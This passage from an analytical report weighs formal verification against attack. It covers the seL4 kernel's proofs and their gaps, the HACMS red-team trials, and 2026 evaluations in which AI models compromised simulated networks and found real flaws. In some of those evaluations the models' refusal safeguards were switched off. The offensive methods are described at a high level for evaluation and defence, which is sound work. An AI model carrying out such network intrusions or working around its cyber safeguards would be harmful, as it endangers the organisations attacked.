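A bigger omission is that attackers choose where to attack. Suppose an attacker who used to spread its effort over all 200 parts now ignores the 150 proved ones and puts everything into the other 50, so that each gets four times the effort. If that raises each part's chance of failing to 4%, the system survives with probability 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, the same as with no proofs. Extra effort probably brings diminishing returns, and the defender can also concentrate on those 50 parts, so the actual probability of survival lies somewhere between 13% and 52%. This is still a strong reason to doubt estimates that hold the attacker's behaviour fixed.

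Attackers choose among organisations too. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many poorly defended companies have been safe because there are too few skilled criminals to attack them all. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. AI lowers the cost of each extra attack, so these companies become worth attacking. Murphy and Stone accept that some well-equipped companies may realistically be able to verify all their software, but think most are nowhere near it.

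Finally, in the illustration any breach is final, although organisations usually recover. Faghani models how an intruder spreads through a network and finds that a breach dies out if defenders clean up compromised machines faster than the intruder gains new ones. For example, if each compromised machine leads to another every two days, defenders must clean machines in less than two days on average. Unpatched flaws speed up the spread, and dividing a network into sealed segments slows it.

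In Faghani's simulation of a network built around a few hubs, doubling repair capacity left a lower risk (0.66) than weakening the links between systems by 60% (0.83). Doing both left a risk of 0.62. Yet Faghani claims in his abstract that segmentation can reduce the spread of a breach in such networks more than faster repair does. He chose the simulation's parameters himself, so the ranking might change with measurements from a real organisation.

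### Illustration: finding flaws against replacing parts

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers find any given flaw at a rate of 5% a month, while defenders replace old parts with proved ones at 2% a month. If both rates are constant, the probability that attackers find a flaw before defenders replace the part containing it is the attackers' rate divided by the sum of the two, 5/(5 + 2), or about 71%. If defenders replace parts at 4% a month, the probability falls to 5/(5 + 4), or about 56%.

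Doubling the speed of replacement therefore helps less than one might expect. Defenders would have to replace parts at 45% a month to bring the share of flaws found first down to 10%. If AI doubles both original rates, the share stays at 71%, because 10/(10 + 4) equals 5/(5 + 2), though everything happens twice as fast.

More detailed models give less reason to expect defence to keep pace when AI speeds up both sides equally. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats unpatched flaws as a queue that a flaw leaves when someone exploits or patches it. If AI speeds up both sides equally and also speeds up the arrival of new flaws, successful exploits can still rise more than proportionally.

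*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also accounts for attackers drawing others to the same flaw. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws. In a simplified calculation where the number of attackers working on a flaw grows at rate *g* and defenders patch it at rate *p*, the expected exposure is 1/(*p* − *g*) attacker-months for each initial attacker. With *g* at 10% a month and *p* at 20%, that is 10 attacker-months. If patching slows to 12%, exposure rises to 50 attacker-months, and at 10% or less it has no limit.

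Assuming constant rates favours defenders. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) describes real patching as bursty, with some flaws staying open far longer than the average. Suppose defenders replace half the parts at 4% a month and never touch the other half. The average is still 2%, but attackers now find about 78% of flaws first instead of 71%. Replacements can also introduce new flaws. If one in four does so, a uniform 2% rate falls to an effective replacement rate of 1.5%, and the attackers' share rises to about 77%. How long replacement takes in practice has to be estimated from the evidence on cost.

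### Earlier access for defenders

One way to change these rates is differential access, which means giving defenders powerful AI before attackers have it, or giving them a better version. A developer can do this by vetting users, or by reserving the most dangerous abilities for a few trusted organisations. Anthropic reported in a May 2026 update, quoted by Resilient Cyber, that about 50 partners in its Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Anthropic concluded that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch flaws.

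A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they can repair flaws before attackers catch up. If defenders find 100 flaws and repair 20 a month, and attackers get an equally good tool after three months, 40 flaws will still be open at that point. To close them all in time, defenders would need a five-month head start or a repair rate of about 34 a month.

Software fixes also give attackers information. Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* explains that an attacker can compare the old and new code to see what a fix changed, before most users have installed it. It reports that researchers at Epoch AI used the openly available model GLM 5.3 to build attacks on Firefox from information available when each version came out, and that the attacks worked on six versions. Mozilla now plans to stagger some fixes to give attackers fewer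 clues at once. Open models also limit how long a head start can last. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that AI companies' monitoring of misuse will matter less as people run powerful models on their own machines.

Early access also can't help a company that doesn't install the patches it already has. ISRG wants AI audits to be cheap enough for most developers to afford, but says that some projects lack a way to update their users quickly. Large vendors like Mozilla are best placed to use early access, and they were already among the better defended.

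*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that a better model may not protect defenders where a capability inherently favours attack, especially once performance approaches a ceiling and nobody can gain a further lead. For example, a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a weaker model designed. The ceiling in software is better for defenders, because when both sides can find every flaw, the defender can repair them all. Differential access therefore makes more sense for software than for biology.

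The benefit of a head start also depends on how defenders use it. In the second illustration, suppose AI lets them patch each flaw at a rate of 6% a month while they continue replacing parts at 2%. Attackers then find 5/(5 + 2 + 6), or about 38%, of flaws first. Once attackers have the same AI and search twice as fast, their share rises to 10/(10 + 2 + 6), or about 56%. If defenders instead use the head start to write proofs and replace parts, the parts they finish stay protected after attackers catch up, as long as the trusted base remains sound.

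## What the proof of the seL4 kernel establishes

The seL4 microkernel is a good case for studying how large a trusted base is in practice, because its developers have published the proofs, the assumptions and many of the faults found since they finished the main proof in July 2009.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so an attacker who takes it over controls every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) estimates that mainstream systems contain thousands of faults, based on their tens of millions of lines of code and a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. Heiser helped create seL4, so he is not neutral, but his estimate is conventional. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines because it leaves out whatever can run outside the kernel, including file systems, networking and device drivers. It keeps the mechanisms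 for dividing up memory and processor time and for passing messages between programs.

### Four descriptions of one kernel

The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel. NICTA, the Australian research institute where the team then worked, sets them out as layers in *Above and Beyond seL4 Noninterference and Binary Verification PT 1* (2013).

1. The abstract specification describes what each kernel operation may do, without describing how.
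2. The executable model, which the team derived from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, fixes the algorithms and data structures.
3. The C code is what the kernel's programmers wrote.
4. The binary is the machine code that the processor runs.

The link between neighbouring layers is refinement, which means that the upper layer allows every behaviour of the lower one. For example, an abstract specification might let the kernel run any program that is ready, while the model below it always picks the one with the highest priority. The model does less than the specification permits, which is fine. If *B*(X) is the set of everything that layer X can do, the whole chain is:

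*B*(binary) ⊆ *B*(C code) ⊆ *B*(model) ⊆ *B*(specification)

Ammann wanted the same inclusion between a real system and its model, but for seL4 a proof checker can confirm it, because every layer is a mathematical object. The specification contains no behaviour in which the kernel crashes or writes past the end of an array, so the C code has none either. A reader can learn what the kernel can do from the specification alone.

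The team proved the upper steps in the proof checker Isabelle/HOL and added the step from C to binary later. The original paper, also titled *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct, but Heiser notes that the compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines and is probably buggy. The team built tools that compare the compiler's output with the C code and prove that the two behave alike. On processors where the tools work, this removes the compiler from the trusted base without proving it correct.

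Since a specification can itself permit a leak, the team also proved theorems about the specification, and these depend on how seL4 controls access.

### Capabilities

A capability is an unforgeable token that combines a reference to one object, such as a block of memory or a communication channel, with a set of rights over it. For instance, a program can't stop another program unless it holds a capability for that program's thread. The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory, and programs refer to them only by position. A program that names an empty position gets no access. A program that holds a capability can give another program a copy with the same rights or fewer, and can revoke the copy later.

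Most operating systems use access-control lists instead, which record what each user may do. Heiser points out that this leaves them open to the "confused deputy" attack. Suppose an attacker without permission to write to a file asks a privileged backup service to overwrite it. The service has permission, so the operating system allows the write. With capabilities, the attacker would have to pass the service a token for the file, which the attacker does not have.

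Capabilities also govern memory. After startup the kernel allocates no memory for itself, so a program that requests a new kernel object has to supply the memory from its own share. An attacker therefore can't bring the machine down by exhausting the kernel's memory.

### The security theorems

The designer of a system writes a policy *P*, which lists the components and the authority each has over the others. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains the two main theorems about it. The first, authority confinement, means that nobody ever gains more authority than the policy gives. Let *auth*(*s*) be the authority that all the capabilities confer when the system is in state *s*. For a suitable policy:

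if *auth*(*s*) ⊆ *P*, then *auth*(*s′*) ⊆ *P* for every later state *s′*

The second theorem is integrity. Suppose component A runs and takes the system from state *s* to state *s′*. Then for every piece of data *x*:

*x*(*s′*) = *x*(*s*), unless *P* allows A to change *x*

Neither theorem assumes anything about A's code, so both hold when an attacker has written it, however capable the attacker.

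Confidentiality is a version of the strict isolation property, which compares two runs. Two states are equivalent, written *s* ~ *t*, if they agree on everything that component B is entitled to learn, directly or through permitted intermediaries. If one run starts from *s* and the other from *t*, B's own data stays identical across the two runs, so nothing B sees can depend on a secret. This property is called intransitive noninterference, where "intransitive" means that a policy can let A inform a filter, and the filter inform B, without letting A inform B directly.

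Refinement automatically preserves integrity, which concerns one run at a time, but it doesn't generally preserve confidentiality. If a specification allows a program to receive either 0 or 1, a kernel that always delivers a bit of someone's password would refine it, because the specification permits both values. The confidentiality theorem therefore has to take a form that refinement preserves. NICTA (2013) presented it for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C, with the restrictions that devices don't access memory directly and don't deliver interrupts.

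### A compromised network driver and a pump

Suppose a water company controls a pump with a small computer running seL4, and gives three components these capabilities:

| Component | What it may touch |
|---|---|
| Network driver | Its own memory, the network card, a channel for sending to the gateway |
| Gateway | Its own memory, the channel from the driver, a channel for sending to the pump controller |
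| Pump controller | Its own memory, the motor, the channel from the gateway |

The gateway passes on only commands that carry the operator's digital signature. Its design resembles that of the drone in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, where an encryption component sits between the radio and the flight computer.

Now an attacker sends a malformed packet, exploits a flaw in the driver and gains full control of it. The attacker tries to overwrite the pump controller's memory, but the driver has no capability for that memory, and authority confinement prevents it from obtaining one. The attacker then makes strange kernel calls to try to take over the kernel, but functional correctness means the C code has no bug to trigger. Because *P* gives the driver no authority over the controller, nothing the driver does can change the controller's data.

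The attacker can still send the gateway a forged command to run the pump dry. The gateway will reject it if the gateway's own code is correct, but the kernel proof doesn't cover that code. The code is small, so it is a good candidate for its own proof. The attacker can also discard genuine commands, so the controller must be able to run safely without contact. Anyone who steals the operator's signing key can send commands that the gateway will accept.

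A more serious problem is that network cards write incoming packets into memory themselves, a feature called direct memory access (DMA), and the driver tells them where. A compromised driver could give the card an address inside the pump controller's memory or the kernel's. The card would then write there even though the driver never does, and the theorems assume that no device does this.

### Size and labour

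Donaldson puts the refinement proofs at about 165,000 lines, or about 19 for every line of C. The complete development, including frameworks, libraries and generated proofs, had some 200,000 lines, and the proofs have since grown to well over a million. Heiser puts the first proof of functional correctness at 11 person-years, excluding the reusable frameworks, which is roughly 770 lines of C per person-year. He says that conventionally engineered high-assurance code costs as much and comes without a guarantee, but he thinks verification is worth the effort only for software that many systems reuse.

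Changing the kernel also takes a lot of labour. Donaldson cites the team's report that adding reply capabilities, which let a program answer a request it has received, took about a person-year of re-verification, or about a tenth of the original labour.

Heiser says that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as large would then take 100 times the labour, or about 1,100 person-years. Splitting it into ten independent modules would cut this to 110, but he calls that estimate highly optimistic, and the parts of a microkernel depend on one another too closely to split. Programs that run on top of the kernel are easier to separate because the kernel enforces the boundaries between them. In LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group is building on seL4, most components of one reference design have fewer than 500 lines. Early trials suggest that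 automatic tools can verify components of that size one at a time, and the group expects to finish in 2027.

### Which processors have which proofs

The proofs apply to particular processors and settings. The table combines Heiser's account with *Verified Configurations* and later announcements from the seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel.

| Processor | C code correct | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary correct |
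|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Announced |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes, except a shortcut for fast messages | No | No |

When Heiser wrote, the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm was unfinished. Proofcraft, founded by leaders of the original verification, has since completed it, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. For RISC-V, the Foundation's *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* describes the binary proof as complete, but the configuration list shows a binary proof only for one 32-bit Arm board.

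The row for Intel and AMD matters most for existing infrastructure, because those processors run most servers and industrial PCs. The proof there excludes the hardware support for virtual machines, which a company would need to keep its old Windows or Linux software. In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a critical flaw in that unproved code. The flaw let a malicious virtual machine, working with the program that manages it, run its own code inside the kernel.

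### The assumptions, one by one

seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, despite more than 15 years of testing and use. It also reports small defects in every class of unproved code, even in verified configurations. This is the project's own account, but its release notes do record faults of the second kind.

For every processor in the table, the proofs assume that the hardware works as its model predicts. Heiser notes that nothing guarantees that a chip follows its published instruction set. Cosmic rays can corrupt memory by chance, and an attacker can corrupt it deliberately with Rowhammer, in which a program reads some memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring ones change. The attack needs no physical access. *seL4 as a CPU Driver* (2024) objects more broadly that a modern chip is a collection of processors running untrustworthy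 firmware, so the processor that runs seL4 does not have sole control of the machine.

No verified configuration covers the boot code, which prepares the machine before the kernel reaches the state where the proof begins. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* puts this code at about 1,200 lines. The seL4 team did prove an earlier version of this code correct against a precise specification.

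Hand-written assembly, about 340 lines on Arm and a similar amount on other architectures, handles entry to the kernel and direct control of the hardware, including the processor's caches. The proof doesn't cover this code in any configuration either. The July 2026 release fixed a fault in it that affected every earlier version on some 32-bit Arm configurations, including verified ones. A program with enough capabilities could crash the system by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer in use. Systems built with the project's standard frameworks don't give their components those capabilities.

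The boot code and assembly come to about 1,500 lines, few enough for experts to review by hand, but experts still missed the cache fault for years. The next release, 17.0.0, fixed more problems in unproved code, and the foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting some of them.

Designers can deal with direct memory access in two ways. One is to use an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach. LionsOS uses it to contain old Linux drivers, but no verified configuration of seL4 accounts for it, so the proofs don't cover a system that relies on it. The other is to prove that the driver never gives the card a bad address. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Michal Podhradsky of Galois describes verifying an existing Ethernet driver against a model of the device that his team derived from its datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warns that datasheets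 are often wrong or incomplete, and his group extracts its models from an open chip design instead. That isn't possible for most commercial network cards, because their makers don't publish the designs.

Timing channels affect only the confidentiality theorem. A timing channel is a way of learning a secret from how long something takes. For example, a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast cache, where a read might take a few nanoseconds, compared with about a hundred from main memory. A spy program can fill the cache with its own data, let the victim program run, and then time its own reads. Slow reads reveal which parts of the cache the victim used, and those can depend on the victim's secret key.

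Heiser says that the proofs can't exclude this on any processor, because the formal model of the hardware leaves out time. His group proposes time protection, which clears the shared parts of the processor whenever the kernel switches between security domains and makes every switch take the same time. According to Sison (2026), the Intel-type and Arm processors tested in earlier work lacked instructions for clearing many of those parts, so some channels could not be closed. Sison's team is adding time protection to the seL4 proofs and has built new communication mechanisms for it on an experimental RISC-V chip.

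The pump controller could avoid most of this problem if its gateway checked commands with a public key instead of a secret one. A compromised driver might learn a secret key by timing and then forge commands, but a public key can only check signatures, not create them. A cloud company whose customers share processors cannot avoid the problem so easily, because it has to protect its customers' secrets.

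Every proof also assumes that the kernel runs on a single processor core, because the proofs reason step by step and a second core could change the same data between two steps. Multicore versions exist without proofs, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a crash in one of them on Arm. The planned solution is to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core, and Heiser says its verification is in progress. This design may also be faster, since Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reported in 2026 that the lock in the existing multicore version can add around 50% to the time critical operations take.

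Verification of seL4's control over processor time has advanced since Heiser's article. A newer version of seL4 can limit a network driver to, say, 2 microseconds in every 10, so that a compromised driver can't starve the pump controller of processor time. Heiser described this version as unverified and expected the proof in 2027. The foundation has since announced a proof of functional correctness for it on RISC-V, and work on 64-bit Arm continues. The proof effort also uncovered some of the faults fixed in the July 2026 release.

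Finally, the proofs depend on the tools that check them. The foundation thinks an error in Isabelle is very unlikely to matter, because Isabelle's trusted core is small and a separate program can recheck the proofs. The Lean flaws of July 2026 are a reason for some caution, although Lean is a different system. The foundation has less confidence in two of the tools that compare the C code with the binary. It admits that one argument, about how the kernel's own memory accesses behave, relies on people having listed all the necessary conditions.

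### A verified kernel with everything in one partition

Installing seL4 doesn't by itself make a system secure. Suppose the water company runs its old control software, a single Linux program containing the driver, gateway and pump controller, in one virtual machine on seL4. An attacker who takes over the driver can also control the pump. The integrity theorem still holds, but it doesn't protect the pump controller from the driver, because the policy lets the virtual machine change everything inside it.

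The result is much the same if the company creates three partitions and then gives them unrestricted access to each other. MITRE's *MID-087*, security guidance for makers of embedded devices, warns against both mistakes. Andronick argues more broadly in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 doesn't mean you have a verified kernel, and that a verified kernel doesn't guarantee that the system on top of it is isolated.

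*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how to move an existing system to seL4 in stages, as Boeing engineers did with an autonomous helicopter. They first put all the old software into one virtual machine, which adds no security but makes the next stage possible. They then split it into several partitions with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the most critical parts as small programs running directly on seL4. They left the camera software in a Linux virtual machine, on the assumption that an attacker would eventually break into it.

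Setting up the partitions can introduce errors, because a system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. The team's tools generate these from a diagram of components and channels, along with a proof that the result matches the diagram. Someone must still judge informally whether the diagram gives the system the security its owner wants.

The method works best when a system has a natural place for a narrow boundary, such as the one between the network and the pump. A hospital's records program has to read every patient's file and answer requests from hundreds of staff. seL4 can keep the rest of the machine away from those files, but an attacker who takes over the program gets all of them. Protecting them would require a proof about the program itself, or a redesign that splits it into parts that can each read only some of the files.

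## Attack trials on verified and ordinary systems

Another way to test the assumptions behind a proof is to hire skilled people to attack the finished machine. DARPA did this on a large scale in HACMS, the programme that Ammann cites as evidence for verified software. According to Defense News, it ran from 2012 to 2016 and ended with a demonstration flight in 2017.

### HACMS as an experiment

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe the rules of the trials in *The HACMS program*. They managed the programme, so they know it well but aren't neutral. The red team of professional testers had no physical access to the vehicles but knew everything about them, including the design and all the source code. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can launch them against many machines at once.

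The researchers developed their methods on an open-source quadcopter. Engineers with access to Boeing's proprietary Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that flies itself but can carry up to two pilots, then applied the methods to it.

The red team had six weeks with each vehicle before anyone changed the software, and found serious flaws in all of them. They could order the quadcopter in mid-flight to ignore its operator, and they could also crash the operator's computer and take over the controls. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in 2013 they gained enough access to the helicopter to crash it or send it wherever they liked. DARPA's later account, *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, adds that Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack the helicopter.

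The researchers then worked in three 18-month phases. After each, the red team checked that the vehicles still did their job and tried again to break in.

In the first phase the researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 of 100,000 lines according to DARPA. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a new language that produces only memory-safe code. They proved that the whole system was memory-safe, that it discarded every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that any valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually reach the motor controller. These proofs did not establish full correctness, because software that flew the quadcopter badly could have all three properties.

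The red team had another six weeks to disrupt the rebuilt quadcopter by radio, and failed. This result is less impressive because the original quadcopter did not check who was sending it commands. Ordinary engineers could have prevented the takeover in the first trial by adding that check, without formal proofs.

In the much harder second phase, the researchers gave the quadcopter a separate mission computer running seL4, with the security-critical code in one partition and a Linux system with camera software in another. They gave the red team root access, meaning full administrator control, inside the Linux partition. After six weeks the testers could destroy the camera software but could not get out of the partition or disturb the vehicle. They attacked again while the quadcopter was flying, with the same result. Because the testers started inside the system, this trial is evidence about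 seL4's isolation as well as about radio security.

### Moving the helicopter onto seL4

Little Bird has a flight computer, which flies it, and a mission computer, which talks to the ground station and navigates by camera. The mission computer originally ran one large application on Linux, so a break-in anywhere exposed everything, and DARPA says that the red team easily went on from there to the flight computer. Boeing's engineers did most of the work of changing this. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a simplified version, called a seismic security retrofit after the practice of strengthening old buildings against earthquakes:

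1. The engineers put the whole application, including Linux, into one virtual machine on seL4.
2. They split the application into three partitions. One Linux virtual machine talked to the ground station, another handled the camera, and a small program gave both of them access to the network. Smaller partitions would have given stronger isolation, but at the cost of more redesign and more time spent passing messages.
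3. They replaced the ground-station virtual machine with small programs for communication, encryption and mission management, but kept the camera software on Linux because rewriting it would have cost more than it was worth.
4. They worked out what an attacker could do from each partition. From the camera's, the attacker could only send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives. From the network program, the attacker could alter or inject packets but could not forge a command, because the traffic is encrypted.

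The kernel and the generated partition layout have proofs, although the proof for the program that sets up the partitions at startup covered a model of the program, not its code. The three programs from step 3 were written in Ivory, so they were memory-safe, but nobody had proved that they did the right thing. The network program was ordinary C. The argument that combined these parts into a claim about the whole aircraft was informal, and it assumed that nobody could break the encryption.

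A retrofit helps less if the system's layout changes while it runs, or if the system has no natural place for a narrow boundary.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew a routine course around hills near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick that someone had inserted during maintenance. The attack took over some subsystems but didn't affect the flight. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the helicopter flew itself and the safety pilot never touched the controls, but DARPA says two test pilots were at the controls. This discrepancy doesn't affect the security result, but it is a reason for some caution about DARPA's other claims, including that nobody has hacked the system since and that hackers at the DEF CON conference failed to hack the drone.

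### What HACMS left untested

The testers never attacked the hardware, because the programme assumed that it was correct. Physical attacks and radio jamming were also out of scope. Excluding physical attacks makes sense when the concern is a remote attacker, but excluding hardware is harder to justify, because a Rowhammer attack on memory needs only a program running on the machine. A tester with root access to the Linux partition would have been well placed to try one. HACMS therefore tested seL4's isolation mainly where the proof already covered it, and left out hardware faults, which are one of the proof's known gaps.

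It did test things between the proved parts, such as the interfaces the engineers designed by hand. The researchers wanted the red team to find assumptions they had missed there.

The programme also had no control group. The vehicles got a verified kernel, memory-safe languages, narrow channels and proper checks on commands at roughly the same time. To measure what the proof added, DARPA would have needed another helicopter with the same partitions on a well-tested but unverified kernel. If the red team had also failed against that helicopter, most of the credit would belong to the partitioning, which is much easier to copy than the proof.

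The failed attacks are weak statistical evidence. There were four, on the first-phase quadcopter, the second-phase quadcopter and helicopter, and the 2017 flight. Attackers with an even chance each time would fail all four one time in 16, and these attempts weren't independent. The result is convincing mainly because the testers had the source code and a foothold, and because a proof explained why they could get no further.

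### AI attackers on simulated networks

The best-known attack trials of 2026 used AI models as the attackers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs many of them on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it.

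According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts in spring 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

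That rise could partly be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes in the 20 attempts about 18% of the time. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of progress. It simulates an industrial control system, and the earlier version of Mythos Preview never finished it because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

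Other companies' models were close behind. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 later nearly completed it on average, and openly available models trailed the leaders by about seven months on this test (The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*).

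AISI built both ranges with flaws for the attacker to find. The ranges had no human defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said in the spring that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

It then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Nobody planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6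 Astra, with one more run lost to an unrelated fault.

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

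Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watching it.
- One of Windows' stronger defences for stored credentials was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards.
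- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login.

Other conditions made the test harder, since the simulated company had no old, forgotten machines and no staff to deceive, and AISI gave the models no human help. AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do. Peter Haigh of the British cyber security centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a good security team. But he thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British companies' networks on their own, given those companies' usual defences.

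The safeguards also restrain the AI, and it is uncertain how much they would help outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in a test, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Haigh expects openly available models, which lack OpenAI's safeguards, to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

Specialists spent months securing a small network and other specialists reviewed it, but a configuration error still left an opening that nobody intended. Proof can help with this kind of mistake. But Help Net Security reports that the models used protocol analysis and cryptography as well as knowledge of operating systems, and a proof about each machine's kernel would not have covered the protocols between the machines. It also would not have limited what an attacker could do with the administrator's account,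 since the administrator is supposed to control everything.

### AI attackers on real software

AISI's simulated networks contain real products, but AISI chose how to combine them. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on current software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

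Irregular had sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions were not a good guide to what a model would find difficult. The zeros in the last row come from only seven elite challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A model that could solve 35% of such challenges would fail all seven about 5% of the time. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets, which is true of its trial but doesn't rule out a modest success rate.

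In September, OpenAI gave a more alarming assessment, rating Astra as having reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI defines this as being able, without human help, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra used two previously unknown flaws during a test meant to cover recently published ones. The two assessments are compatible, because "hardened" can describe anything from a carefully configured Windows network to the targets in Irregular's top tier.

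Irregular describes three of the new flaws only in general terms, since some may still be unfixed. Two were memory errors, which memory-safe code rules out. One let an attacker with network access run commands on a widely used open-source database, including its latest release. The other was in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' programs. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would need another flaw to take over an ordinary browser.

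The third flaw let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them on an up-to-date phone. From Irregular's description, this is an error in how the phone enforces permissions, which can occur in memory-safe code. A proof would exclude it only if the specification included the rule about messages. This is a small example, and Irregular doesn't give the programming languages of its targets, so the trial can't show how much better memory-safe software resists attack overall.

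Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a much larger search for flaws, meant to help defenders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, some decades old, and then let selected technology companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their products.

The ages of some flaws are more informative than the total. Besides the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, SoTA Letters mentions one in the Linux kernel that nobody had noticed since 2003, although thousands of people could have read the code. Review by many skilled people is the main alternative to proof for software this important, and it evidently misses flaws that a model can find cheaply.

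### Comparing the trials

| Trial | Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS, before the changes | Professional testers, six weeks | Ordinary quadcopter and helicopter | Seized control |
| HACMS, second phase | Professional testers, six weeks, root access to one partition | Same vehicles rebuilt on seL4 | Confined to the partition |
| The Last Ones, spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Weakly defended simulated network | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 |
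| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, median 15.4 hours | Hardened simulated network | 12 of 12 |
| Irregular's challenges, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Real software and devices | 86 of 226 |

Comparing the second row with the last three does not establish that proof stops attackers where ordinary hardening fails, because the attackers differed and their tasks were very different. People attacked the verified vehicles about a decade ago, while AI models attacked systems without such proofs. A helicopter's mission computer has a few narrow channels, while a company network is meant to connect hundreds of things. A fair comparison would hold the attacker or the target fixed.

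None of the published accounts of these AI trials describes an attack on seL4 or on another component with a proof of full correctness. The research for this report did not include a search for such tests elsewhere. The known cases involve flaws in the trusted base. GPT-5.6 Sol helped to find one of the July flaws in Lean's proof checker, and Anthropic reported some of the faults in seL4's unproved code that release 17.0.0 fixed. One would expect a capable attacker to look in the trusted base, but two cases are too few to tell how often such searches succeed.

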